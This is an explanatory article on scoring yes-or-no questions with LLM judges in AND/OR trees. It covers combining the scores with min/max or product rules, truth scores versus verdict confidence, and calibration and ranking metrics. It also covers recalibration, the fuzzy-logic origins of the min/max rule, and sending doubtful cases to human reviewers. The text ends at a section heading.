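# Combining the confidence of LLM judgements in AND/OR trees and sending uncertain cases to human reviewers

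## How a decision becomes a tree of LLM judgements

An AND/OR tree breaks a yes-or-no question into smaller ones. The question to decide is the root, and each question below it either splits further or is a leaf, a question simple enough to answer directly. An AND node is true if all its children are true, and an OR node is true if at least one child is. In a growing number of systems, a large language model (LLM) answers the leaves and gives a confidence score for each answer. A formula combines these scores into one score for the root. If that score is clear enough, software decides the case, and otherwise a person does.

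Take a research office that holds a dataset about people and wants to publish it. Its rule allows release if the file no longer contains direct identifiers, such as names and phone numbers, and if one of two further conditions holds. Either the people consented, or the file groups them in cells of at least 20, so that no published row describes fewer than 20 people. An LLM reads the file and its paperwork and scores the three leaves:

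```
May the office release the dataset?               AND (root)
├── Is the file free of direct identifiers?       0.95
└── Is there consent or sufficient grouping?      OR
    ├── Did the people consent?                   0.60
    └── Does every cell hold at least 20 people?  0.85
```

The numbers are truth scores, estimates from 0 to 1 of whether a condition is true. The root has no score yet. Computing one requires a rule for AND and a rule for OR, and there are several to choose from.

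### LLM judges and the case for splitting

An LLM judge is a language model prompted with criteria and asked for a score, a ranking or a verdict. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) distinguishes judges that score one text at a time, judges that pick the better of two, and checklist judges that work through specific questions. A leaf in a tree is closest to a checklist item. LLM judges are attractive because they can assess more text than human raters, who handle nuance but are slow and expensive. Older automatic measures only count how many word sequences a text shares with a reference (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026, *JEV-as-a-Judge*). But LLM judges are biased towards long answers and towards phrasing like the model's own, according to Yu, who also cites an experiment in which a GPT-4 judge gave high rankings to a meaningless reply written in a persuasive style.

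A verdict on one criterion is easier to obtain than a score for the office's whole rule, although a single prompt asking for one number would be the simplest design. *Prosa* (2026), an evaluation of language models on Brazilian Portuguese chats, explains that a judge giving a single score has to merge many considerations, which is hard to reproduce, hides the reasons and takes a strong model to do well. One overall score also wouldn't show the office's privacy officer where to look, whereas the three leaf scores show that consent is the weak spot. Each leaf rests on its own evidence, so if the officer finds a folder of signed consent forms, only the consent score has to change before the formula is used to recalculate the overall result.

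*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this kind. Its method estimates whether an AI agent, an LLM that acts on its own by using software tools, has completed its task. One agent had to create a support case. It first entered a status that the system rejected, then corrected the entry and finished the job. The evidence for the leaf on policy compliance included the rejection but not the correction, so that leaf scored 0.10 and the root fell to 0.08. The estimate was badly wrong, but a user could see which leaf had caused it, check that step and overrule the score.

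Decent evidence suggests that splitting a decision into smaller judgements makes LLM judges agree more. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, the rank correlation between judges rose from 0.35 to 0.82 after a fixed checklist replaced free-form scoring. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) turned Korean court judgments into trees of issues and compared issue-by-issue scoring with a single score from 0 to 10. The judges agreed more closely when scoring issue by issue, even though the single-score prompt contained the full court judgment.

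Judges that agree can still share a mistake, so agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Lee and colleagues brought in two groups of licensed lawyers, who agreed with each other at 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The GPT and Gemini models reached 0.62 to 0.74 with the lawyers, and the model the team examined in detail was too lenient, accepting legal concepts that were similar but different. Nguyen and Ghose (2026), in *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, found the same gap between agreement and accuracy with summaries. Their checklist, with a trained model to combine its answers, raised agreement between judges from 0.84 to 0.96. But the share of "yes" answers alone predicted human ratings of coherence worse than one ordinary prompt did. The trained model fixed this, so the method of combining answers mattered as well as splitting the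 judgement into a checklist.

Splitting a judgement can also make it less accurate. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked judges whether a reference text fully supported an answer, counting omissions against it. On ASQA, a set of questions whose full answers have several parts, judges that checked each claim in the answer separately were 7 to 16 points less accurate than judges with a single overall rubric. A list of an answer's claims doesn't include what the answer leaves out. Judges that broke up the reference instead did 12 to 21 points better than those with the overall rubric. (The labels were strict and mechanically constructed, and the first result reversed on a small set that a human labelled less strictly.) The research office's leaves should therefore come from the release rule. If they came from the claims in an application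 that never mentioned consent, no leaf would cover it.

### AND, OR and NOT in practice

The OR in these trees is inclusive, so a file with both consent and sufficient grouping also passes. An AND requires every condition to hold, so a file that still has names in it fails even with perfect consent.

A third operator, NOT, swaps true and false, and takes a truth score x to 1 − x. A leaf that asks whether the file still contains direct identifiers, with a score of 0.05, therefore carries the same information as the first leaf in the example. Rules in medicine and law need NOT all the time because they are full of exclusions and exceptions. Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Cohort Discovery*, a survey of LLM-assisted recruitment for clinical trials, treat a patient as eligible when every inclusion criterion holds and no exclusion criterion does:

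eligible = (I₁ AND I₂ AND …) AND NOT (E₁ OR E₂ OR …)

Matching patients to clinical trials is perhaps the most mature use. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, a review, reports that TrialGPT judged 87.3% of criteria correctly and cut screening time by 42.6% in a user study, though nobody has yet shown the same gain in routine work at trial sites. *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (2025) warns that requiring a 100% match, as an AND of all the criteria does, often excludes patients who might still be eligible under fewer, more practical constraints.

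Legal tests can take the same form. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) represent provisions of EU law as trees whose root is a legal consequence, such as the processing of personal data being lawful. Besides AND and OR nodes, the trees have negated versions of each, NAND (true unless all children are true) and NOR (true only if no child is true).

The third use is checking an agent's finished work. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) has 130 long web-search tasks, each with its own tree of yes-or-no checks. The trees average 50 nodes, 34 of them leaves, and the largest has 603 nodes. If a "critical" child fails, its parent fails, so a node with only critical children is an AND. Other children earn partial credit, which a plain AND/OR tree cannot represent. Human reviewers found the automated judges correct 99% of the time. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate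 a web browser, uses critical nodes in the same way.

### From the rule to a decision

The first step is to build the tree. If a written rule exists, a person can copy its structure, as the research office did. Otherwise an LLM drafts the tree. In the method of King and colleagues, the root claim is that the agent completed its task. A model splits that claim into sub-claims that are each necessary and together sufficient, so every split is an AND. For a coding agent told to fix a faulty averaging function, the sub-claims might be that the bug is gone and that there are no new defects.

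Drafting a tree also requires judgement. Vernie and Grabmair had nine LLMs turn ten EU provisions into trees, then searched for sets of facts on which two trees for the same provision gave opposite results. They found many, even between trees with largely matching structures. In one case, the trees disagreed on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits law enforcement from using a system that categorises people by race from biometric data. The models split evenly on this question, and legal commentary on the provision shows the same divide.

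Next, each leaf needs evidence and a score. King and colleagues use one LLM call to pull relevant events from the agent's record, attach them to leaves, and label each event as supporting the claim, undermining it or leaving it unverified. They include the last label because agents often fail by not confirming that an action worked. A separate call for each leaf then reads that evidence, along with a shortened record, and returns a probability. Li and colleagues put the price of GPT-6 at about $12 per 1,000 judgements. At that price, a tree of 34 leaves would cost about 40 cents per case. King and colleagues spent 4 to 7 cents on a whole tree using a small open-weight model.

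The next step is to combine the leaf scores into a root score. Many designs take the lowest score at an AND and the highest at an OR, while King and colleagues multiply. Some systems use no formula. In *LegalGraphRAG* (2026), another LLM prompt receives lists of proven and disproven elements and decides whether a law applies, which brings back some of the opacity that splitting the decision was meant to remove. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) instead uses a logic solver in VERDICT, a system for trial matching. LLMs read the trial's criteria and the patient's record, and mark each condition as observed, filled in by a stated policy, or unresolved. The solver then derives the decision, so the same facts under the same policy always give the same result, and a clinician can change one condition and run it again. The LLMs can still misread the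 record, but any mistakes are visible in how the conditions are marked.

The last step compares the root score with a threshold. Li and colleagues do this for single judgements. They accept a cheap judge's verdict if its probability is high enough, and otherwise send the question to a slower, stronger model. Escalation works the same way, with a human reviewer in place of the stronger model. The research office would release the file automatically if the root score cleared the threshold, and would otherwise pass the file, or only the doubtful leaf, to the privacy officer.

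### Calibration and discrimination

All of this relies on the scores meaning something, and scores can be good or bad in two separate ways.

A judge is calibrated when its confidence matches how often the claims it scores are true. Suppose a judge gives 0.80 to the consent leaf for ten different datasets. It is calibrated at that level if the people had consented in eight of the ten, and overconfident if they had consented in only five. Expected calibration error (ECE) is a weighted average of such gaps, so lower is better. To calculate it, cases are sorted into bins by score. The gap in each bin is the difference between the average score and the share of cases that were true, and each gap is weighted by the number of cases in the bin. For example, if seven of ten leaves scored 0.90 are true and six of ten scored 0.60 are true, the gaps are 0.20 and 0, and the ECE is 0.10.

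Discrimination is how well the scores rank true cases above false ones. Suppose two datasets that have consent get scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two that lack it get 0.7 and 0.2. Pairing each true case with each false one gives four pairs, and the true case scores higher in three of them. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the share of pairs ordered correctly, here 0.75, with each tie counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5.

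The Brier score is the average squared difference between score and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false. For the same four datasets it is (0.1² + 0.4² + 0.7² + 0.2²) / 4 = 0.175. It depends on both qualities, and lower is better.

A judge can be well calibrated but rank leaves poorly, or the reverse. If 70% of leaves are true and a judge scores every leaf 0.70, its ECE is zero but its AUROC is 0.5, so its scores are useless for choosing which cases a person should see. A judge that scores every true leaf 0.55 and every false leaf 0.50 ranks them perfectly but is badly calibrated.

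King and colleagues tested a baseline that behaved much like the first judge. It scores an agent's run by the probability a second model assigns to the agent's final action. On SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, its ECE was 0.10, almost the same as the 0.09 of their tree method. But its scores clustered around 0.69, near the overall success rate of 0.73, and its AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The tree method's AUROC was only 0.57.

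They also tested how much of the benefit comes from scoring leaves separately. On 495 development runs they compared three set-ups with the same model:

| Set-up | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt describes how to split the claim, and the model gives one score | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| The model sees the finished tree and evidence, and gives one score | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| The model scores each leaf, and a formula multiplies the scores | 0.10 | 0.68 |

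Showing the model a tree barely helped. Scoring the leaves one by one and combining the results brought the scores much closer to real success rates, but ranked runs slightly worse than the plain prompt did. This is a limitation for escalation, because an office with time to check fifty of the month's approvals would pick the fifty with the lowest scores, and only the ranking determines which fifty those are.

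## What the score at a node means and where it comes from

The 0.60 on the research office's consent leaf is a truth score, but many systems collect a verdict confidence instead. They prompt the model for a yes or no, and then for its confidence in that answer. If the model outputs "no, 0.95" on consent, its confidence that the people did not consent is 0.95, so the truth score is 0.05.

### Truth score and verdict confidence

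For a question with two possible answers, the conversion is short. If c is the verdict confidence and p the truth score, then:

p = c for a yes
p = 1 − c for a no

In the other direction, the verdict is yes when p is above 0.5, and c is the larger of p and 1 − p. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) uses this formula for c to decide which claims need a stronger model. Truth scores of 0.05 and 0.95 therefore give equal confidence in their verdicts, and only scores near 0.5 indicate doubt.

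Truth scores and verdict confidences look the same in a log file, but confusing them causes mistakes as soon as a formula combines them. The min/max rule takes truth scores. Suppose the office's software applies it to verdict confidences instead. The file still has names in it, so the identifier leaf returns "no, 0.95", and the other branch returns "yes, 0.55". The minimum is 0.55, which looks doubtful, so the software sends the file to the privacy officer, even though the names alone are enough for a no. The truth scores are 0.05 and 0.55. Their minimum is 0.05, which means no with 0.95 confidence.

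At an OR the mistake is more serious. Suppose the consent leaf returns "no, 0.95" and the grouping leaf returns "no, 0.55". The maximum confidence is 0.95, so the software refuses the file without sending it to a reviewer. But the truth scores are 0.05 and 0.45, and their maximum is 0.45, so the OR is a no with a confidence of 0.55. If the grouping is sufficient, the office has refused a file it could have released.

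| Node | Leaf answers | Rule applied to verdict confidence | Rule applied to truth scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | no 0.95, yes 0.55 | min = 0.55, needless review | min(0.05, 0.55) = 0.05, a no at 0.95 |
| OR | no 0.95, no 0.55 | max = 0.95, doubtful case hidden | max(0.05, 0.45) = 0.45, a no at 0.55 |

The mistaken version never overstates confidence at an AND and never understates it at an OR. Under the min/max rule, an AND with at least one no is as certain as its most certain no, and that can't be lower than the smallest confidence among all the children, which is the figure the mistaken version uses. At an OR, the correct figure is the confidence of one particular child, while the mistaken version always takes the largest. Understated confidence can lead to a needless review, which takes some of the officer's time but which the officer will notice. Overstated confidence can keep an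 uncertain case from being reviewed, so nobody sees it.

The conversion only works with exactly two answers. If a judge may also reply "insufficient evidence", a no at 0.60 leaves 0.40 to divide between the other two replies, so the truth score could be anything from 0 to 0.40. The conversion also assumes that the scores for yes and no add up to 1. Li and colleagues checked this with JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each label and writes no text. They asked it about 48 examples in both directions ("is it A?" and "is it B?"), and the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.045 on average. Even that small gap could push a borderline case over a threshold. It is safer to ask the judge at every leaf for the truth score directly, in fixed wording.

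### What a middling score can mean

The consent leaf's score of 0.60 could have several causes. The form may be in the folder but worded so confusingly that the model is unsure what people agreed to. The form may be missing, in which case no reader could tell from the folder what they agreed to. Or the form may clearly permit "research use", but lawyers disagree about whether that includes publication.

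Each cause needs a different response. A stronger model or a patient human can work through convoluted wording. If a form is missing, someone has to ask the research team for it. The legal disagreement needs an office policy, which will then settle every later file with the same wording. With only a single number, all of these cases go into one queue and can't be told apart.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) shows all three problems. It is a benchmark of 2,526 references that tests how well LLMs and other tools spot fabricated or faulty citations. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the genuine papers from 2021 to 2023, and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025, which were newer than its training data. It was unsure about unfamiliar papers and treated them as fakes. When instructed to answer "uncertain" about papers it could not recall, it wrongly flagged none of the recent papers it still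 judged, but it declined to judge 94% of the recent references and 53% of the older ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more selective with the same instruction, declining to judge 49% of the recent references and 9% of the older ones.

When the models could search databases, they tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although each database lacks many real papers, and Sonnet 4.6's false alarm rate more than tripled. Conferences also disagree about what counts as a hallucinated citation, for instance when a real paper is cited with the wrong venue, and a model cannot settle this by reading more carefully. When Kim and colleagues counted flags on real but misdescribed papers as false alarms, 16 of 20 tool set-ups changed rank and a different one came first.

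Missing evidence does not reliably lower the score. Li and colleagues had three judges look for hallucinations in 200 general responses without reference text to check against. The judges agreed with the human labels only 54% to 56% of the time, close to chance, yet their average confidence ranged from 0.91 to 0.96.

This is a good reason to record missing evidence separately from the score. *MiniVer-V* (2026), a paper on checking claims in short videos, includes "insufficient" as a verdict alongside "supported" and "refuted". One of its comparison methods relabels any verdict with a confidence below 0.8 as insufficient. That method would miss most cases like those of Li and colleagues, where the confidence stays high. In a tree, each leaf could return a truth score and a short status (evidence complete, evidence missing or rule unclear), much as VERDICT marks conditions as unresolved.

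### Getting a score out of a model

The simplest method is to ask the model for a confidence score along with its answer. This works with any model and costs almost nothing, but the wording of the request matters a lot. *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon Web Services that writes rules for detecting web attacks and has an LLM judge vet them. At first, the model produced a confidence score for each rule as it wrote the rule. The scores always fell between 0.7 and 0.9 and did not separate good rules from bad ones.

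A separate prompt did better. It asked how likely the rule was to miss some malicious requests and how likely the rule was to target something that merely correlates with the vulnerability. The team subtracted each answer from 1 and multiplied the results. On 100 rules, this score had an AUROC of 0.75 and an ECE of 0.17. Asking about faults also worked better than asking whether the rule was right. The office could do the same by asking whether the file still contains direct identifiers and subtracting the score from 1.

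The RuleForge figures are somewhat uncertain. An automatic test decided whether each rule was good, based on the reputation of the internet addresses that the rule matched in real traffic. The judge also belonged to the same model family as the rule writer, so it may have favoured the rules. Garg and colleagues compared the judge's reasoning with an expert's on nine rules. The reasoning matched on six, and the judge was too confident on the other three.

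In repeated sampling, the software asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the replies, and uses the share of yeses as the truth score, so the model never has to give a number. Seven yeses out of ten give 0.70. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used ten replies, which costs about ten times as much as one and allows only eleven different scores. If the model misreads the consent form the same way every time and wrongly answers yes, the score is still 1.0.

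The third method reads the model's token probabilities. Before an LLM writes each token (a word or part of one), it computes a number called a logit for every candidate. If the only allowed answers are "yes" and "no", the softmax formula turns their two logits into a truth score:

p(yes) = e^(logit of yes) / (e^(logit of yes) + e^(logit of no))

If the logits for "yes" and "no" are 2 and 0, the score for "yes" is e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88. This takes only one call to the model, but the provider has to expose the logits. The logits also depend on everything the model has already written. After a paragraph arguing that the people consented, "yes" is a very likely next word even if the argument is poor.

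The earlier paper *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wagner, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) turned this weakness into a test. Its method has the model argue for each possible answer, then reads the probability of every answer after every argument. Suppose "yes" gets 0.9 after the argument for yes and 0.2 after the argument for no. The verdict mostly follows whichever argument came before it, and with an average of 0.55 the method would normally label it uncertain. An answer that stays likely after both arguments counts as certain. A yes-or-no leaf needs six calls, two to write the arguments and four to read the probabilities.

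It isn't clear which method is best. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared stated and token probabilities on 490 pairs of chatbot responses. The average gap between the probability and the actual frequency was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. In the group with the highest token probabilities, the first response had a predicted 98% chance of being better but was better only 61% of the time. Higher stated probabilities didn't always mean more wins either, since responses scored around 0.69 won less often than those around 0.43. Tian and colleagues found that the best method varied by model. For GPT-4o, stated confidence had the lowest ECE, at 0.39, compared with 0.47 for sampling and 0.45 for token probabilities. For Mistral-Nemo, token probabilities had the lowest ECE, but it was still very high at 0.65.

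### How overconfident LLM judges are

In the main study of overconfidence in LLM judges, Tian and colleagues tested 14 models on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One answer in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong. When the models stated their confidence, Qwen3-235B was the best calibrated, with an ECE of 0.12 and an accuracy of 77%. GPT-4o mostly gave confidences between 0.90 and 1.00 but was right only half the time.

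The figures for the weakest models are hard to interpret. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy was 20%, although guessing would give about 50%. The scoring may have counted ties or unusable replies as errors. If so, the model's ECE of 0.74 partly reflects those replies and not only overconfidence.

These models are also old now. Li and colleagues ran newer ones on the same 350 pairs and on 1,500 mostly easier pairs from the RewardBench benchmark. GPT-6 got 93% right on JudgeBench, and its high confidence scores were mostly accurate. Among its verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 or more, 2.0% were wrong on JudgeBench and 3.5% on RewardBench.

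For human review, however, the location of the remaining errors matters more. GPT-6 had a confidence of at least 0.9 in a quarter of its errors on JudgeBench and 41% of those on RewardBench. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 68% and 53%. An office that reviewed only verdicts below 0.9 would miss all of these errors. A judge can be quite well calibrated at the top of the scale and still make many of its mistakes there, because most of its verdicts are there.

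Faulty labels can also make a judge look overconfident. On HaluEval, a set of answers to check against supplied evidence, about 10% of GPT-6's confident verdicts disagreed with the benchmark's labels. A person rechecked the disputed answers in a sample of 240, and correcting the labels reduced GPT-6's errors from 32 to 4.

*Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) studied question answering rather than judging. It measured 33 models' confidence in their own answers to as many as 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions. The median model gave a confidence of 90 or more out of 100 on 91% of the questions. The average AUROC was still 0.70, so the small differences near the top of the scale carried some information, but AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.81 across models.

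Cacioli also found that, for one model, the software had filled in 980 of 1,500 confidence values with a default of 50 because it could not find a number in the model's replies. The same fault could occur in any tree, where the default would look like a truth score of 0.50 and be mistaken for real doubt.

### Recalibration on labelled cases

If a judge is consistently overconfident, the office can correct its scores using past cases with known answers. Suppose the office finds that people had consented in only 70% of the files where the consent leaf scored 0.90. It can then replace 0.90 with 0.70. Isotonic regression makes such corrections across the whole scale without reversing the order of any two scores.

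*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in question answering, isotonic regression cut the ECE of one small model's stated confidence from 0.32 to 0.04 on a trivia benchmark. On a set of school mathematics problems, the ECE was already low and rose from 0.014 to 0.019.

Temperature scaling is a simpler correction that divides the logits by a single number, T. A T above 1 pulls scores towards the middle, and a T below 1 pushes them outwards. Li and colleagues fitted T for JEV on small samples from three benchmarks and got 0.65, 2.15 and 4.45. On new cases, the correction improved the probabilities for one benchmark and worsened them for the other two.

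A correction fitted to one kind of question may therefore make the scores for another kind worse. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines whether corrections for LLM judges transfer between tasks, and notes that earlier studies of judge confidence had not tested this. The office should assume that corrections don't transfer, and collect labelled cases separately for the consent leaf and the identifier leaf.

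Labelled cases can also produce a range instead of a corrected score. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction for judges that give ratings from 1 to 5. In its basic form, the method measures how far the judge's ratings fall from human ones on labelled cases, finds the distance that covers, say, 90% of them, and extends each new rating by that distance in both directions. The human rating then falls inside the range at least 90% of the time, provided the new cases resemble the labelled ones.

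The guarantee is only useful if the range is narrow. For GPT-4o mini's ratings of whether summaries were consistent with their source, one method achieved 90% with a range about 0.7 points wide. For ratings of reasoning, where each dataset had only around 200 examples, the narrowest ranges that achieved 90% were 2.9 to 3.8 points wide on a scale that spans 4 points, so they ruled out very little. The equivalent for a yes-or-no leaf would be a result that includes both answers, which a person would have to review.

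Recalibration can't repair a poor ranking within a leaf, because a strictly increasing correction leaves the order of the scores unchanged, as Landesberg proves. The order can change between leaves, since each leaf has its own correction. If the grouping leaf's 0.85 becomes 0.55 while the consent leaf's 0.60 stays the same, the OR would take its score from the consent leaf instead of the grouping leaf under the min/max rule.

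### Scores bunched on a few values

A threshold can only separate cases that have different scores. Kim and colleagues compared the F1 of eight LLM citation checkers at the best possible threshold with their F1 at the default of 0.5. F1 combines the share of bad references caught with the share of flags that were right. For seven of the eight, the gain was less than 0.35 percentage points, because the confidences took so few distinct values that moving the threshold changed almost nothing. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 8.2 points, but only by wrongly flagging 34% of the genuine references.

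Suppose the office has 1,000 consent scores, of which 600 are 0.95, 300 are 0.90 and 100 are 0.85. Thresholds of 0.91 and 0.94 send the same 400 files to the privacy officer. If the officer has time to check 200, no threshold will send exactly that many, because one just above 0.85 sends 100 and one just above 0.90 sends 400. The 300 files at 0.90 are tied, so their scores can't be used to decide which of them to check first.

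Asking for a finer scale doesn't necessarily help. In Landesberg's main experiment, a GPT-5 judge could rate responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Two responses to the same prompt tied 66.5% of the time. When asked directly which of two tied responses was better, the judge chose correctly in 78.5% of the pairs where it picked one, so it could make distinctions that its ratings didn't show. A leaf usually has no second response to compare, so a tree can't easily use pairwise comparison.

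The choice of threshold matters too. At a threshold of 50 out of 100, 24 of the 33 models that Cacioli tested were unusable for filtering, because they gave nearly all their wrong answers a confidence above 50. At a threshold between 90 and 95, where the scores varied, 28 or 29 of the models separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance, though some only barely.

The min/max rule never creates a new value, so scores that are bunched at the leaves stay bunched at the root. If every leaf in a tree of ANDs and ORs scores 0.85, 0.90 or 0.95, the root must also have one of those three scores.

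## Taking the minimum at AND and the maximum at OR

Under the min/max rule, an AND node takes the lowest truth score among its children and an OR node takes the highest. The research office's OR takes the higher of 0.60 for consent and 0.85 for grouping. The root then takes the lower of that result and the 0.95 for identifiers:

OR = max(0.60, 0.85) = 0.85
root = min(0.95, 0.85) = 0.85

The consent leaf's score could be anything from 0 to 0.85 without changing the root's score. The rule was developed largely outside probability theory, and this result looks odd if the scores are probabilities, since a file with two ways to qualify should be more likely to qualify than a file with only one.

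### Where the rule comes from

The simplest version has three truth values: true, false and unknown. *Lukasiewicz's Three-Valued Logic*, from the Wolfram Demonstrations Project, writes them as 1, 0 and 1/2, and dates Jan Łukasiewicz's logic of this kind to 1920 and Stephen Kleene's to 1938. The two logics differ over "if … then" but have the same AND and OR. *Kleene's Logic, Generalized* (Fitting, 1991) orders the values false, unknown, true, so that an AND takes the lowest value among its parts and an OR takes the highest. The Open Logic Project, an open textbook, explains the idea with a computer that works out both parts at once. The computer can stop as soon as one part of an AND is false or one part of an OR is true, because the other part can't change the answer.

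Fitting also describes a version for intervals, which suits a leaf with missing evidence. The lower and upper ends are combined separately, each by the same rule as single scores. Suppose the consent form is missing, so the consent score could be anything from 0 to 1. The OR then lies between 0.85 and 1, and the root between 0.85 and 0.95. The office doesn't need the form if it releases files at 0.80 or above, but if its threshold is 0.90, the form could change the decision and someone should ask for it.

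*Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965) extended the rule to every number between 0 and 1. A fuzzy set is a class in which each item has a grade of membership. In the class of numbers much greater than 1, for instance, Zadeh gave 10 a grade of 0.2 and 100 a grade of 0.95. An item's grade in the intersection of two fuzzy sets (AND) is the lower of its two grades, and its grade in the union (OR) is the higher. If its grade in a set is x, its grade in the complement (NOT) is 1 − x. Zadeh compared each grade to the mesh size of a sieve. When one sieve sits below another, a grain has to get through both, so the finer mesh sets the limit. When they sit side by side, a grain can go through either, so the coarser mesh sets the limit. Any tree of ANDs and ORs therefore corresponds to a network of sieves, which is equivalent to a single sieve whose mesh size is the root's score.

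Zadeh also suggested two cut-offs. An object belongs to the set if its grade reaches the upper one and does not belong if its grade is at or below the lower one. Otherwise, its status is indeterminate. This gives Kleene's three values. An office might run its reviews the same way, releasing files that score above the upper cut-off, refusing those below the lower one and sending the rest to a person.

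But Zadeh called fuzzy sets "completely nonstatistical in nature". A grade of 0.2 for the number 10 measures how well 10 fits the vague phrase "much greater than 1", not the chance that it does, and more information about 10 would not remove the vagueness. The 0.85 at the grouping leaf instead expresses doubt about whether every cell holds at least 20 people, which is either true or false. Zadeh's reasons for the rule therefore don't automatically apply to an LLM's truth scores. The same paper also defined the product of two grades as another way to combine them.

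Expert systems, programs that applied rules written by human specialists, used the minimum and maximum in a way closer to their present use. MYCIN, from the mid-1970s, diagnosed meningitis and blood infections. It used certainty factors, numbers from −1 to 1 where 0 means no evidence either way. The "if" part of a MYCIN rule was an AND of conditions, and its certainty was the lowest among them. An OR inside a condition took the highest. MYCIN dropped a rule if the certainty of its "if" part could not exceed 0.2. Further conditions can never raise a minimum, so one condition at or below 0.2 was enough to drop the rule, and the program could skip any further questions to the doctor about it. A tree of LLM judgements can skip calls in the same way.

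MYCIN took the maximum at OR, but when two separate rules reached the same conclusion, it gave that conclusion a higher certainty than either rule did alone. If the rules themselves were certain and their "if" parts had certainties of 0.60 and 0.85, the conclusion got 0.60 + 0.85 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.94. PROSPECTOR, a system of the same period that assessed sites for mineral deposits, also took the minimum for AND and the maximum for OR, but it updated probabilities when a piece of evidence only made a hypothesis more or less likely. Both systems used one rule for combining conditions and another for accumulating evidence, and the office should too. A signed form and a letter from an ethics board are two pieces of evidence for one condition, so they belong together in the consent leaf, because an OR that takes the maximum would count only the stronger of the two.

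Certainty factors became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems, according to *The Certainty-Factor Model*. Edward Shortliffe developed them with Bruce Buchanan for MYCIN. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which Shortliffe later wrote with Heckerman, sets out their faults and recommends belief networks, which look similar but follow probability theory.

### Repeating a question changes nothing

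Mathematicians also looked for axioms that would single out min and max. Richard Bellman and Magnus Giertz found a set of six in 1973, and Voxman and Goetschel (1983), in *A note on the characterization of the max and min operators*, showed that three were enough. Dombi and Vas, in *Basic theoretical treatment of fuzzy connectives*, argue that the early axioms were meant to defend min and max but only described them through other properties. They add that when researchers first tested the proposed fuzzy operations against practice, the operations did not match it. The axioms are still useful because each one can be checked against the requirements of a tree of LLM judgements.

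Most of this work takes place within a class of AND operators called t-norms. Klement, Mesiar and Pap (2004), in *Triangular norms. Position paper I*, define a t-norm as a function T that combines two scores into one and meets four conditions:

- The order of the two scores makes no difference.
- With three or more scores, the grouping makes no difference.
- Raising a score never lowers the result.
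- Combining a score with 1 leaves it unchanged, so T(x, 1) = x.

The minimum and the product both qualify. The minimum is the only t-norm for which repetition changes nothing, meaning that T(a, a) = a for every score a. The proof takes two lines. Let a be the smaller of two scores a and b. Raising a score never lowers the result, so

a = T(a, a) ≤ T(a, b) ≤ T(a, 1) = a

Both ends equal a, so T(a, b), which lies between them, must also equal a, the smaller score. The OR operators mirror the t-norms, because "A or B" is the same as "not (not A and not B)". The same argument with the inequalities reversed therefore leaves the maximum as the only choice for OR.

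Repeating a question doesn't change the minimum or maximum, which matters when an LLM drafts the tree, since it may put the same question in several ways. If the identifier question appears five times under an AND, scoring 0.95 each time, the minimum is still 0.95, while the product falls to 0.77. Repetition under an OR is more dangerous because it can make one doubtful question look nearly certain. If the consent question appears five times with a score of 0.60, the maximum is still 0.60, but the independence rule gives 1 − 0.4⁵ = 0.99.

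The wording of a rule can also make a leaf repeat. The office's rule, "no identifiers, and either consent or grouping", could also read "either no identifiers and consent, or no identifiers and grouping". The two versions mean the same thing, and min/max gives 0.85 for both. The independence rule gives 0.95 × 0.94 = 0.89 for the first version but 1 − (1 − 0.57)(1 − 0.81) = 0.92 for the second, because it treats the two copies of the identifier leaf as separate facts.

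Requiring scores to stay the same under this kind of rewriting also leads to min and max. Kreinovich, Batyrshin and colleagues, in *In Alsina et al. Derivation of Min-Max Fuzzy Logic from Distributivity*, give a short version of a 1983 proof by Claudi Alsina, Enric Trillas and Llorenç Valverde. The proof assumes that "a or (b and c)" always scores the same as "(a or b) and (a or c)". When b and c are both 0, the left side is a, because an AND of two zeros is 0 and an OR of a with 0 is a. The right side is "a and a". So "a and a" must equal a, and the two-line proof above completes the argument.

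The benefit is smaller in practice than in the algebra, because an LLM rarely returns identical scores for different wordings of the same question. If five wordings score 0.95, 0.91, 0.97, 0.93 and 0.88, the minimum is 0.88, and further wordings can lower it but never raise it. The proof also covers only t-norms. Averaging leaves identical scores unchanged too, but it isn't a t-norm, because averaging 0.60 with 1 (certainty) gives 0.80 instead of 0.60. When conditions really are different, there is no reason to expect that adding one should leave the combined confidence unchanged.

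### Only the order of the scores matters

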